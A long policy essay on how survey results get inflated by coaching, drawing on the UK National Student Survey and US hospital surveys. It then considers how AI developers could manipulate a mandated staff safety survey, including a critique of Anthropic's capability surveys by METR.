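A regulator that can't detect gentle, repeated coaching can still forbid it or reduce the incentive for it. The most developed ban protects students rather than staff, and applies to the National Student Survey (NSS), for which a Kingston lecturer told her students to turn a four into a five.

### What the National Student Survey bans

The Office for Students (OfS), England's higher education regulator, manages the NSS for funding bodies across the UK. Its current procedure, *National Student Survey 2026* (2025), defines *inappropriate influence* as anything that may encourage students to give answers other than their true opinion. The OfS judges a message by how students perceived it, regardless of what the speaker meant. Kingston University's defence that the lecturer may not have meant her remarks entirely literally would therefore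 fail under this rule. A careless lecturer can also break it without knowing.

The Office for Students' *National Student Survey* page on promotion gives practical advice from Ipsos, the company that collects the answers, on how to apply the definition.

| Staff may | Staff may not |
|---|---|
| Encourage every eligible student to take part | Recommend an answer or supply examples |
| Tell students to interpret the questions as they wish | Explain what a question or the answer scale means |
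| Hold voluntary sessions for completing the survey | Make sessions compulsory, or sit beside students as they answer |
| Describe improvements that earlier feedback led to | Link the survey to league tables, job prospects or the value of a degree |

The procedure also bans discouraging respondents from choosing any particular point on the scale, so an email like the one at South Loop Elementary School would clearly breach it. But a lecturer may still try to influence responses by listing last year's improvements and none of its failures.

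The survey's rules had existed since it began, but the OfS's predecessor, the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), published them only in 2016. A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Linking NSS scores to job prospects is ‘inappropriate influence’, says Hefce* (2016) objected to the ban on mentioning league tables, arguing that it was immoral to make tutors hide true facts from students, since the survey exists to inform league tables and employers. The current procedure partly meets this objection by allowing factual information about how people use the results, provided that universities consider how students will take it.

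The objection is stronger for staff than for students. A final-year student loses little if nobody mentions employers, whereas an employee of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) could have lost her job if Congress had abolished the agency. As a compromise, the survey contractor could state the consequences once, in the invitation, and managers could say nothing about them until the survey closes.

### From complaint to penalty

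Students can complain by emailing the OfS, which aims to reply within five working days. It considers anonymous complaints only if the issues and evidence seem significant enough. If it sees a clear breach and enough evidence, it normally removes the complainant's name and asks the university to investigate itself. The university should choose a senior person independent of those accused to investigate. It has 20 working days to report, preferably in no more than five pages.

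A panel of OfS officials then reads the report and advises a director, who decides whether inappropriate influence occurred and whether it could have materially affected the results. If the director finds both, the OfS can demand an action plan, audit the university's handling of the next survey, withhold the results, publish the previous year's instead, or survey some of the students again at the university's expense. It will also consider whether the breach makes the university a greater regulatory risk.

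Withholding results as a penalty also discards the answers of students who responded honestly, and a course that expected terrible scores might be glad to have none. A repeat survey looks better, because the second set of answers would show roughly how much coaching had inflated the first, much as retests in Chicago exposed forged exam answers.

Times Higher Education obtained HEFCE's record of complaints under freedom of information law, and the Office for Students later published its own figures.

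| Period | Complaints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years under HEFCE | 30 | Of 27 concluded cases, 4 led to suppressed results and 17 to other action; 6 lacked evidence |
| 2018 to 2020 | 31 | The OfS found a breach in 24 |
| 2023 to 2026 | Unknown | The OfS suppressed no results for inappropriate influence |

In six of the HEFCE cases, complainants suspected staff of helping to fill in the answers. The later allegations include staff standing over students and a bonus for whoever got the most surveys completed.

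The last row comes from the yearly quality reports of the regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), from *National Student Survey 2023* (2023) to *National Student Survey 2026* (2026). Four years without suppression could mean that the ban works, that few people complain, or that the OfS prefers milder penalties.

Kernohan, in *The NSS gets a reprieve*, called the complaints an "annual trickle" and saw no sign of systematic influence. The OfS also commissioned a poll, in which 96% of students who had taken the survey said they felt free to answer honestly. That is reassuring, but 4% of the roughly 310,000 students the survey covers each year would be about 12,000, compared with about ten complaints. Some of the 12,000 may have been thinking of something other than pressure from staff. But a student who had accepted the argument about the value of her degree would have felt free even while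 inflating the scores she gave.

A study for HEFCE found that 6.1% of online respondents gave the same answer to every question in 2014, up from 1% in 2005, and warned that overzealous promotion could make students rate more generously. The figure for all respondents was 3.8% in the Office for Students' *National Student Survey 2024* (2024). HEFCE published its rules in between, but the questionnaire also changed, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the rules helped.

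### What American hospitals may ask their patients

The rules for HCAHPS, the US hospital patient survey, cover what staff say to patients at the bedside. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, publishes each hospital's scores and uses them to adjust what it pays the hospital. The payment scores count only the most favourable answers, such as "always", so a nurse who keeps using that word with her patients could be prompting them to choose it.

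The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) would let a nurse ask a patient "Are the nurses answering your questions?" but not "Did the nurses always answer your questions?" It would also bar the nurse from asking the patient to rate the stay from 0 to 10. The final version has applied to patients discharged since January 2025, according to the agency's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026).

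The NSS rules depend on how students perceive a message, whereas the HCAHPS guidelines bar activities "primarily intended" to influence how patients respond or which patients respond. Intent is much harder to prove than perception, and a hospital can defend most bedside questions as part of normal care, which the guidelines permit. CMS can hardly monitor these conversations across the more than 4,300 hospitals it oversees.

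The way CMS organises the survey probably protects it better than the rules about wording do. In the second quarter of 2025, 18 approved outside companies handled 99.98% of the surveys. They draw random samples of discharged patients, so a nurse doesn't know which of her patients will receive a questionnaire. Hospitals must not tell the staff who care for patients which patients replied. The companies also check the hospitals' telephone helplines, although the hospitals are their clients.

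An employer could also use an outside company and the same secrecy, but employees have to keep working with the managers they rate, while patients usually answer after they have gone home.

### Who investigates and who can punish

HEFCE refused to name the universities that students had complained about, even those whose results it had suppressed. Its chief executive, Madeleine Atkins, argued that HEFCE relied on universities to investigate themselves and that publicity could hamper those investigations. Times Higher Education replied that openness might encourage more students to come forward.

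The record partly supports Atkins. The OfS found a breach in more than three-quarters of the complaints it received from 2018 to 2020, so self-investigation evidently doesn't always clear the university. But complaints that get that far probably tend to involve a slide or an email, which is hard to explain away. If the only evidence is one student's memory of a seminar, a university will find it much easier to conclude that nothing happened.

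In the NSS, someone outside the university can reject its report and commission another, but Chicago's school district had nobody above it when it cleared the principal of South Loop, a school the district wanted to expand. The CSB employee complained to an inspector general, who can investigate and make recommendations but can't discipline a manager or withdraw a survey score. Each federal agency now runs its own survey, so an agency accused in a complaint may also hold the data.

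The NHS relies more on taking survey tasks away from trusts than on prohibitions, for example by having the contractor send the reminders. It is less clear who would deal with a ward manager who told her nurses to tick "agree". Her own trust would presumably handle it first, and the trust benefits from the higher score.

A complaints procedure for staff would also need to accept anonymous reports, because a nurse may have to work for the same manager for years after complaining, whereas a student who complains about a lecturer will graduate within months. The contractor could take the complaint without passing on the nurse's name, though in a team of 12 the manager might still guess who made it.

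Regulators can also bar the organisation being judged from promoting the survey at all, and the NSS provides a rough test of this. In 2020 the OfS stopped requiring English universities to promote the survey, and Ipsos did more of the follow-up instead. Promotion is still optional in England, while universities in the rest of the UK are expected to do it. In 2026 the response rate was 72.0% in England, 72.5% in Wales, 70.0% in Northern Ireland and 69.6% in Scotland. Requiring promotion therefore seems to add little to response rates, although many English universities may still promote the survey by choice. Hospitals would find it harder to stop promoting surveys, because only a nurse's employer can give her time off the ward to answer.

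### Asking staff whether anyone coached them

The anonymous CSB employee suggested asking colleagues whether they had felt pressured. Any staff survey could include this question at almost no cost. It should ask about specific acts, because people who have accepted a manager's argument may not think of it as pressure. For example, "Did a manager tell you that low scores could harm your workplace?" is easier to answer accurately than "Did you feel free to be honest?"

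Some staff will misremember, and a few will invent an accusation. Suppose 2% of staff report coaching that never took place. A unit with 40 respondents would then have about one false report on average, and would have five or more by chance only about 0.1% of the time. Real coaching should produce more reports than this, since an email or a staff meeting reaches everybody at once.

The main objection to asking staff whether they were coached is that a manager who can coach them on the other questions can coach them on this one. Staff who flatter their employer out of fear or loyalty will also hesitate to report that their manager asked them to. A high count of reports is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a count of zero is only weak evidence that no coaching took place. Answers to this question should also be left out of the published score, or managers will have a reason to influence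 them too.

### Hiding each person's answer

Researchers who study drug use, racism and corruption also question people who are reluctant to answer truthfully, and they have developed ways to estimate how many people have done something without learning which ones did.

In a *list experiment*, the organiser randomly splits staff into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week", and says how many are true without saying which. The other group sees the same four plus a fifth, "A manager suggested how I should answer this survey." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the extra 0.2 must come from the fifth statement, so about 20% of staff were coached.

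If all four harmless statements are true of somebody, a count of five reveals that the sensitive one is true too, so the organiser should include harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person. Respondents may also count carelessly. The method is very imprecise because the number of cyclists varies between the groups too. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 1 in their counts, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. A direct question to all 1,000 would have a margin of 2.5 points, so the list experiment needs about 25 times as many people to be equally precise.

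*Randomised response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, usually works better. Each employee privately thinks of something random that her employer doesn't know, such as her mother's birth month. If the month is between January and September, she says whether "A manager suggested how I should answer" is true or false. If it is later in the year, she does the same for "No manager suggested how I should answer". Nobody else knows which statement she is answering, so a reply of "true" doesn't prove that a manager coached her.

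Let p be the probability of getting the first statement, here 0.75. (It has nothing to do with the p in the earlier model, which was the chance of exposure.) Let π be the share of staff who were coached and λ the share who answer "true". Coached staff answer "true" if they get the first statement, and the rest answer "true" if they get the second:

**λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)**

Solving for π gives Warner's formula:

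**π = (λ + p − 1)/(2p − 1)**

If 35% of staff answer "true", π is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1)/(1.5 − 1), or 0.20, which means one in five was coached. The formula fails when p is 0.5, because the answers then carry no information about coaching.

The margin of error grows as p approaches 0.5, because more of the variation in answers comes from birthdays:

**margin = 1.96 × √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / |2p − 1|**

The next table assumes 1,000 respondents, of whom 20% were coached.

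| p | Margin of error (points) | Chance that someone who answers "true" was coached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct question) | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 69% |
| 0.75 | 5.9 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 15.4 | 27% |

With p at 0.75, the survey needs nearly six times as many people as a direct question would. In a unit of 38, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points, too wide to be useful. These methods suit a national estimate or a very large employer, but they can't identify the ward or office where the coaching took place.

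They also depend on staff following odd instructions. If a fifth of staff answer "false" regardless of their mother's birthday, λ falls from 35% to 28% and the estimate falls from 20% to 6%. Tests against known facts have given mixed results. In 2016 Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro compared several methods with the result of a Mississippi referendum on abortion, and found randomised response came much closer than direct questions. But for a 2013 paper, Felix Wolter and Peter Preisendörfer interviewed people with criminal convictions, and found randomised response was hardly better than a direct question at getting them to admit their convictions.

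An organiser could apply Warner's method to the survey's main questions too. A nurse who feared exposure could then say that she didn't feel safe to speak up, and nobody could prove that she had said so. But even with 5,000 respondents the margin of error would be nearly 3 points, and national NHS results usually move by only one or two points a year. The method also wouldn't stop staff from inflating their answers out of loyalty or because they share an interest in the score. It would be more useful to give the randomised version to one random national sample of staff and the direct version to another. A clear difference between the results would suggest how much fear distorts the ordinary answers.

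### Taking away the neutral answer

The easiest kind of coaching is moving an undecided person to "agree", so a survey can try leaving out the middle option. When the NSS did this in 2023, neutral answers, previously 15% of the total, disappeared, while positive answers rose from 73% to 79% and negative ones from 12% to 20%. More of the neutral group seem to have moved to the negative side than to the positive, but the OfS also rewrote every question that year, so the figures are only a rough guide.

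With no middle option, a manager can no longer raise the percentage of positive answers by telling people to avoid the middle. She has to turn critics into supporters. But people with no opinion have to invent one, and results from the new scale can't be compared with those from earlier years, as the Office for Students warned.

Another person's presence may also affect answers. Students who answered the NSS by telephone in 2025 were on average 2 points more positive than those who answered online, according to the Office for Students' *National Student Survey 2025* (2025), though the telephone group may have been more positive anyway. But if people answer more positively when a stranger is listening, a supervisor in the room is likely to have a bigger effect.

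### Lowering the stakes

All these defences leave the motive for manipulation in place. Illinois weakens it by giving schools credit for taking part in its survey, whatever their scores. Principals then have no official reason to coach answers, but they have a reason to pressure people into replying. The credit also doesn't distinguish schools where people are happy from those where they are miserable. If the results are public, parents may still notice low scores, so some pressure to raise them remains.

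A small weight, like the 5 to 10% in Chicago, keeps some accountability. Principals there still tried to manage the score because it took little effort. A small weight works better alongside a credible penalty. Suppose coaching would raise a school's rating by 0.1 and getting caught would lower it by a full point. Coaching then raises the expected rating unless the chance of getting caught is above about one in ten. If the district halves the survey's weight, a chance of one in twenty is enough to remove that gain. But honest schools also get half as much credit for a real improvement.

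A regulator can also remove the consequences attached to a troublesome question. In 2016 CMS decided to stop counting patients' answers about pain management towards hospital payments, after doctors argued that the link encouraged hospitals to prescribe opioids. Hospitals kept asking the questions for about another year, until new ones about pain communication replaced them. In 2019 CMS removed those as well, leaving no pain questions in the survey.

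Employers could instead judge managers on what they do about the results. A manager with bad scores would then have less to fear, because she could still do well by fixing something. Gallup, which sells staff surveys, has long promoted the idea that managers should act on the results and answer for doing so. This is sensible advice, but Gallup also sells help with acting on results, so its endorsement is not independent evidence that the approach prevents inflation.

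A manager can easily fake action on survey results by producing a plan and holding two meetings without changing anything. If the employer asks staff whether she acted, she then has a reason to influence those answers too. In the Office for Students review, the union representing academics complained that universities often pursue "quick wins" such as returning feedback faster. Faster feedback may well help students, but a university that concentrates on what it can show quickly may neglect harder problems. Somebody outside the manager's department would have to check whether staff got what they asked for.

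Removing the consequences from a staff survey would remove most of the motive to cheat, but probably also much of the reason to read the results, so nobody might act on the honest answers. The Office for Students often heard that governors and senior managers took more notice of the National Student Survey than of any other survey, partly because it was national, independent and official. University leaders said their internal surveys had much lower response rates.

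A regulator could keep some of that attention by using scores only to decide where to send inspectors, and basing its judgement on what they find. Unless some visits were random, managers would still have a reason to inflate their scores, because a good score could keep inspectors away. Inspections also cost far more than publishing a league table.

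## How AI labs could manipulate a mandated staff survey

As of December 2026, no law, bill or published proposal appears to require a staff survey at the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the main duties under California and EU law as incident reporting, model evaluation, risk management and whistleblower protection. The framework discussed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) centres on a mandatory government evaluation of each model before release.

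A regulator might still want a survey, because staff can see problems that outsiders can't. Suppose it required every developer to ask its staff each year whether they agreed with two statements: "I could raise a safety concern without harming my career" and "The company would delay a release if staff found a serious safety problem." Suppose it also supervised developers with low scores more closely.

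Nobody has run a mandated staff survey at AI labs, so most of this section draws inferences from hospitals, schools and federal agencies. But Anthropic has used staff surveys to help judge how capable its own models are, and has published some of the details.

### Anthropic's surveys about its own models

Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the safety policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required the company to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing too well on most of the automated tests for them to rule this out. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its abilities and risks, the decision rested "primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff". Anthropic had been running such surveys since at least May 2025, when it listed one in the system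 card for Claude Opus 4.

In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the tools around it. It asked 18 people a similar question about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Model can already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
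| It probably could after three months' work | 3 | 4 (who gave it a 50% chance) |
| Whom the company asked again | All 5 of the above | Nobody |
| Result after asking again | "0 of 16" | None |

Anthropic said it contacted all five respondents "to clarify their views" because several had given other answers that seemed surprising, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting that it barely sped up their own work. It wrote that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

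METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The other 15 of the 16 participants put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim in its risk report that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

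METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five. But it pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, and that the company followed up only the answers that implied more risk. This selective follow-up matters even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 staff really think the model can do the job and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question. The survey then records six people saying yes, three of them by mistake. Asking those six again brings the count down to three, while asking all 16 again would give the correct count of four. Rechecking only the yes answers gets closer to the truth than the original survey, but it can only lower the count.

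The survey's wording was also leading. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for its next level of safeguards, and its opening line described it as a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called this framing a minor issue. It was more worried that the most sceptical option was "<50% chance", which covered anything from 0% to 49%. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "<1% chance".

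None of this is evidence of deliberate manipulation. Anthropic published the original split of 11, 3 and 2, admitted that it was in a "gray zone", and wrote the detailed safety case anyway, so a different survey result would have changed less than one might think. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though mainly because of evidence outside the survey. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was unimpressed that the company had gone ahead based on a staff survey, but thought every other developer's system was worse.

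For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had the last time, but that it hadn't held one. The numbers could hardly have gone up the last time, because the company had gone back only to people who said yes. If the one and the four are different people, 5 of 18 gave the more worrying answers, about the same share as the original 5 of 16, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. With samples this small, that is hard to interpret.

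By then the answers also mattered less, because Anthropic had changed its threshold. A model would meet the new one if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model, which it illustrated with failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no staff survey among its evaluations.

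Replacing a flawed survey with managers' impressions is not obviously an improvement, since a survey at least produces numbers that an outsider can dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, described the company's marginal risk assessments as "ultimately [...] a function of vibes", though he thought they usually led to good decisions.

### Shares and share sales

No regulator required these surveys. If one did, staff would also have to consider how much money a bad score might cost them, which could be a lot for the many AI staff who are paid partly in shares.

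Staff can unite when their company's future is in doubt, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. At the time, a pending sale would have let staff cash in some of their shares. It is unclear from the letter how many signed for the money, and how many out of loyalty to Altman, distrust of the board or reluctance to be the only one on their team who hadn't.

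Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. In November 2026, it said in an amended S-1, the filing required before a US listing, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, a judgement based on what it expected from future models. Investors therefore already see judgements about safety, and they would probably see a mandated survey's results too if low scores could slow the company's releases.

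Suppose an employee owns $4 million of shares, and each point off the survey score reduces the company's value by 0.1%, which costs her $4,000. With 2,000 respondents, her own answer moves the score by 0.05 points, so answering honestly costs her about $200. That is far more than the 40p the nurse in the earlier example stood to lose, but it is still not much to someone with $4 million, and she may well prefer to tell the truth.

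The money would matter more as an argument for everybody to answer generously. If 200 of the 2,000 changed a critical answer to a favourable one, the score would rise by ten points and each colleague with the same shareholding would be $40,000 better off. Staff could work this out without a manager telling them. Shares could also make some staff more candid, if they expect to keep their shares for years and think a serious accident would make them worthless.

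### Fear

Developers can also use staff shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms, released former staff from them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the journalists' reports.

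An employee who remembers the agreements may not believe a promise that her survey answers are confidential, even though the agreements covered people who were leaving and had nothing to do with surveys. Staff at the US Federal Election Commission similarly had reason to doubt such promises after their comments reached managers.

Staff may fear losing influence more than losing their jobs. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. Staff at leading developers had privately shared serious worries with Gladstone. According to its chief executive, many thought they would probably lose their influence over important decisions if they went public. This is his account of what anonymous people told him, and the report argued for much stronger government action. Still, the fear is plausible,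 and it would apply to a survey if a safety researcher thought colleagues could guess which answers were hers.

Survey results could often hide the views of a small safety team. A team that studies whether models deceive their users might have eight members, too few to meet a reporting threshold of ten. The survey organiser would then combine their answers with those of a department of 400, where they would go unnoticed. A team of 12 would meet the threshold, but if all its members gave the same answer, the published result would reveal what each of them said. The organiser could instead pool small safety teams from several companies. Eight people at each of six developers would make a group of 48, which is large enough to report, but the result could not be used to judge any one company.

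Written comments carry a risk more specific to AI developers, which have excellent language models and years of their employees' messages and documents. A developer could fairly easily ask a model which employee's writing most resembles an anonymous complaint. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but developers' staff would understand better than most people that it is possible. A regulator could avoid the problem by never passing the comments to the company.

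Whistleblower law would give survey respondents limited protection. Kodama and Chen include whistleblower protections among the duties in both California and the EU. But California's new AI law, SB 53, mainly protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report certain dangers or breaches of the law. Ticking "disagree" next to a statement about safety culture probably doesn't count as such a report, so a law requiring the survey would have to protect survey answers explicitly.

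### What an executive could tell staff

No AI developer is known to have coached staff on a safety-culture survey. The closest parallel is the warning about Congress at the US Chemical Safety Board. An AI executive could tell a company-wide meeting that a bad survey result would bring in regulators, delay the next model and help a less careful competitor.

Many staff might believe that an honest low score would make the world more dangerous, especially if they joined the company because they thought it was safer than its rivals. They would then have a moral reason to inflate their answers, beyond money or fear. This is perhaps the most worrying form of shared interest between staff and management, because it would most strongly affect the people who care most about safety.

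A more careful executive could remind staff of the company's published safety policy, the tests it ran before its last release and the security staff it has hired, without mentioning the release that went ahead over a team's objections.

An internal AI assistant could also coach staff. If employees can ask it what a survey question means, whoever writes its instructions can influence the answer. A single sentence such as "mention our anonymous reporting line when staff ask about safety concerns" would affect the answers given to everyone who asked, and no manager would have to say it aloud. A regulator could require developers to keep a record of these instructions, which would make the coaching much easier to prove than a remark in a hospital corridor.

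### Who counts as staff

A developer may not need to influence anybody's answers if it can choose who takes part. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 is a documented example of how much this choice matters. Earlier surveys had focused on the people who used its models most, but this one deliberately included staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. They estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. The company described these estimates as more modest than those in its surveys of heavy users.

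The company sensibly argued for the change on the grounds that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so asking only them could exaggerate what a model can do. But it also acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it. Because a developer could defend either sample, a regulator shouldn't let it choose after seeing which one gives the better result.

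The simplest way for a lab to exclude people is to survey only its direct employees, as the NHS does. At Anthropic, this would leave out workers found through outside platforms who help with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Some of these workers may see more of a model's failures than most employees do.

Employees who resign over safety would no longer be surveyed, which would raise the score. A regulator could send the questionnaire to everyone who had left in the previous 12 months and report their answers separately. The regulator would need to have their personal email addresses before they left, since a company has little reason to help find its critics afterwards.

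Even when safety staff take part, they may hardly affect the result. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, 60 of whom work on safety. Of those 60, 30% think the company would delay a release over a serious problem, compared with 80% of everyone else, including the sales and finance staff. The company's overall score is 79%. If none of the safety staff thought the company would delay, the score would drop only to 78.4%.

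Reporting safety staff separately would reveal the gap, but the company would still decide who counted as safety staff. It could give the title "safety engineer" to 200 satisfied employees who filter spam, and the group's score would rise from 30 to about 68. The regulator would need to define the group by the work people do and check a sample of job descriptions.

### Dates and definitions

An AI developer has far more control than an NHS trust over what happens in the weeks before a survey, because it decides when to launch its models. If the survey always ran in October, the company could announce a popular model in September and leave a controversial one until December. It could also schedule a share sale or bonuses just before the survey, or wait until November to tell staff about an incident.

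Labs would gain much less from timing a launch to coincide with the survey if the regulator spread it over the year, sending it to a different, randomly chosen twelfth of the staff each month. If a launch raised scores by 12 points for one month, the annual score would rise by only one point. A company with 3,000 staff would survey 250 people a month, so the monthly figures would be rough, but nobody needs to act on a single month's results.

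Definitions would be harder to fix. An employee's answer to the statement "I could raise a safety concern without harming my career" depends on what counts as a safety concern. The term could mean a chatbot that gives bad advice to teenagers, weak protection against theft of the model, or a fear that the company's whole strategy is reckless. Employees may well feel free to report the chatbot's bad advice but not to call the strategy reckless.

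A developer could benefit from a very broad definition of "safety concern". Suppose staff raise 100 issues in a year, of which 90 are minor faults that engineers fix within a day and ten are serious objections that managers ignore. If all 100 count as safety concerns, staff can truthfully say that the company deals with 90% of them. A very narrow definition might also help the developer, because employees whose objections didn't qualify couldn't report in the survey how the company handled them.

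Regulators already have trouble with terms like these. Discussing the phrase "critical safety incident", the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the US law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Anthropic's survey had the same problem on a smaller scale, as some staff had apparently been judging Opus 4.6 against a different threshold from the one the company meant. METR also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the tools around the model, while the risk report omitted "modest" and so slightly overstated the result.

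A regulator could leave less room for interpretation by asking about events, for example, "In the past year, did you keep quiet about a risk because you feared the consequences?" It could then ask what kind of risk. The company would have less to explain to its staff about what the question means, because most people know whether they kept quiet.

### A survey that ranks nobody

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, already runs a low-stakes survey. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they might raise, what stops them and how their companies handle concerns. AIWI tells them that it does not compare or rank companies, so making their employer look better or worse "does not help or hurt your employer".

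This removes the official reason to inflate a score. AIWI also does more than most employers to reduce respondents' fear. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI advises people to use their own device on a private network. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey.

The anonymity of AIWI's survey makes it hard to tell who is answering. AIWI says it recruits through entry points it can verify, asks trivial questions that only an insider would be likely to get right, and removes conflicting answers. It promises to collect no metadata, yet says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. There may be an innocent explanation, such as AIWI using the word in two senses, but a nervous employee could reasonably want AIWI to explain.

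AIWI's survey is also open to whoever chooses to take it, and staff who are worried about safety have more reason to seek out a whistleblowers' organisation than staff who aren't. It should therefore be useful for identifying the kinds of problems staff face, but not for estimating how many staff face them. If a mandated survey found no problems with speaking up at any company and AIWI's respondents described dozens, the difference might come from coaching in the mandated survey, self-selection in AIWI's, or both.

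### Six companies are harder to check than 200 hospitals

Most of the statistical signs of manipulation depend on comparing an organisation with many similar ones. If one of 200 hospital trusts has both the largest jump in scores and the largest fall afterwards, the chance of that happening to a particular trust by luck is 1 in 200. With six AI developers, the chance is 1 in 6, so a company's ranking alone can never be very convincing evidence of manipulation.

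A small comparison group is also easy to distort. Suppose a regulator compares one company's gain with the average of the other five, and one of the five has inflated its score by ten points. The average rises by two points, which would help to hide inflation at the first company. In a comparison group of 199 hospitals, the same inflation would raise the average by only 0.05 points. If all six companies tell their staff that low scores invite regulation, the regulator has no company free of that pressure to use as a comparison.

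Even a well-designed experiment could provide only limited evidence that attaching consequences to the survey raises scores. With six companies, a regulator could attach consequences at three chosen at random a year before the other three. The strongest possible result would be for scores to rise more at all three of the chosen companies than at any of the others. Because there are only 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, this would happen by luck 1 time in 20, which barely meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

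The companies aren't very alike, either. Google DeepMind is part of a huge corporation, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly build AI. One may have had an incident in the same month that another launched a new model. Under the NHS method of spreading ranks evenly between 1 and 4, each place among six companies would be worth 0.6 of a point, twice as much as among the eleven ambulance trusts. The companies would therefore have more incentive than the trusts to gain a place, and their cheating would be harder to detect.

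A regulator would have the advantage of large samples, because each company has hundreds or thousands of staff. With 2,000 respondents, a change of several points is very unlikely to be chance. The regulator could also compare teams within the company, and might notice that scores had jumped only where one director held a meeting about the survey. But comparing teams wouldn't help if the chief executive sent the message to everyone on the same day.

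The small number of companies makes other kinds of investigation practical. A regulator could easily interview staff at six developers every year, which it could not do at 200 hospitals.

### What could serve as an audit measure

The obvious checks on a survey score are staff departures and reports to regulators. If a company reports that 90% of its staff trust its handling of safety, but a third of its safety researchers leave within a year, somebody should ask those researchers why they left. The departure rate alone would be hard to interpret, since AI researchers receive many job offers and a safety team of 12 loses a third of its members if four friends leave to start a company. Reports to regulators are also hard to interpret because, as discussed earlier, an increase can mean either more trouble or more trust.

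Outsiders working inside the company could learn much more. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. Before that, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

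Fifteen interviews are too few to estimate a percentage, but they could reveal coaching. If managers had coached 20% of staff, and METR interviewed 15 people chosen at random who all answered honestly, the chance of missing everyone who had been coached would be only 4%. If managers had coached 5%, it would be 46%. The evaluators would have to choose the names themselves from a complete staff list.

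METR has already shown that an outside check can change an assessment. Its review of the Opus 4.6 survey found a respondent who had never directly answered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

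Its independence has limits, though. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use that right, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The later study went ahead on those terms. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

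Keeping information from competitors is a credible reason to redact details of how to train a model. It would be a much weaker reason to redact a finding that a vice-president had told staff how to answer a survey, because that would hardly help a competitor build anything. A regulator could let companies redact technical information but not evidence about the survey. It could also pay the evaluators itself, because evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

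### Why staff might answer honestly anyway

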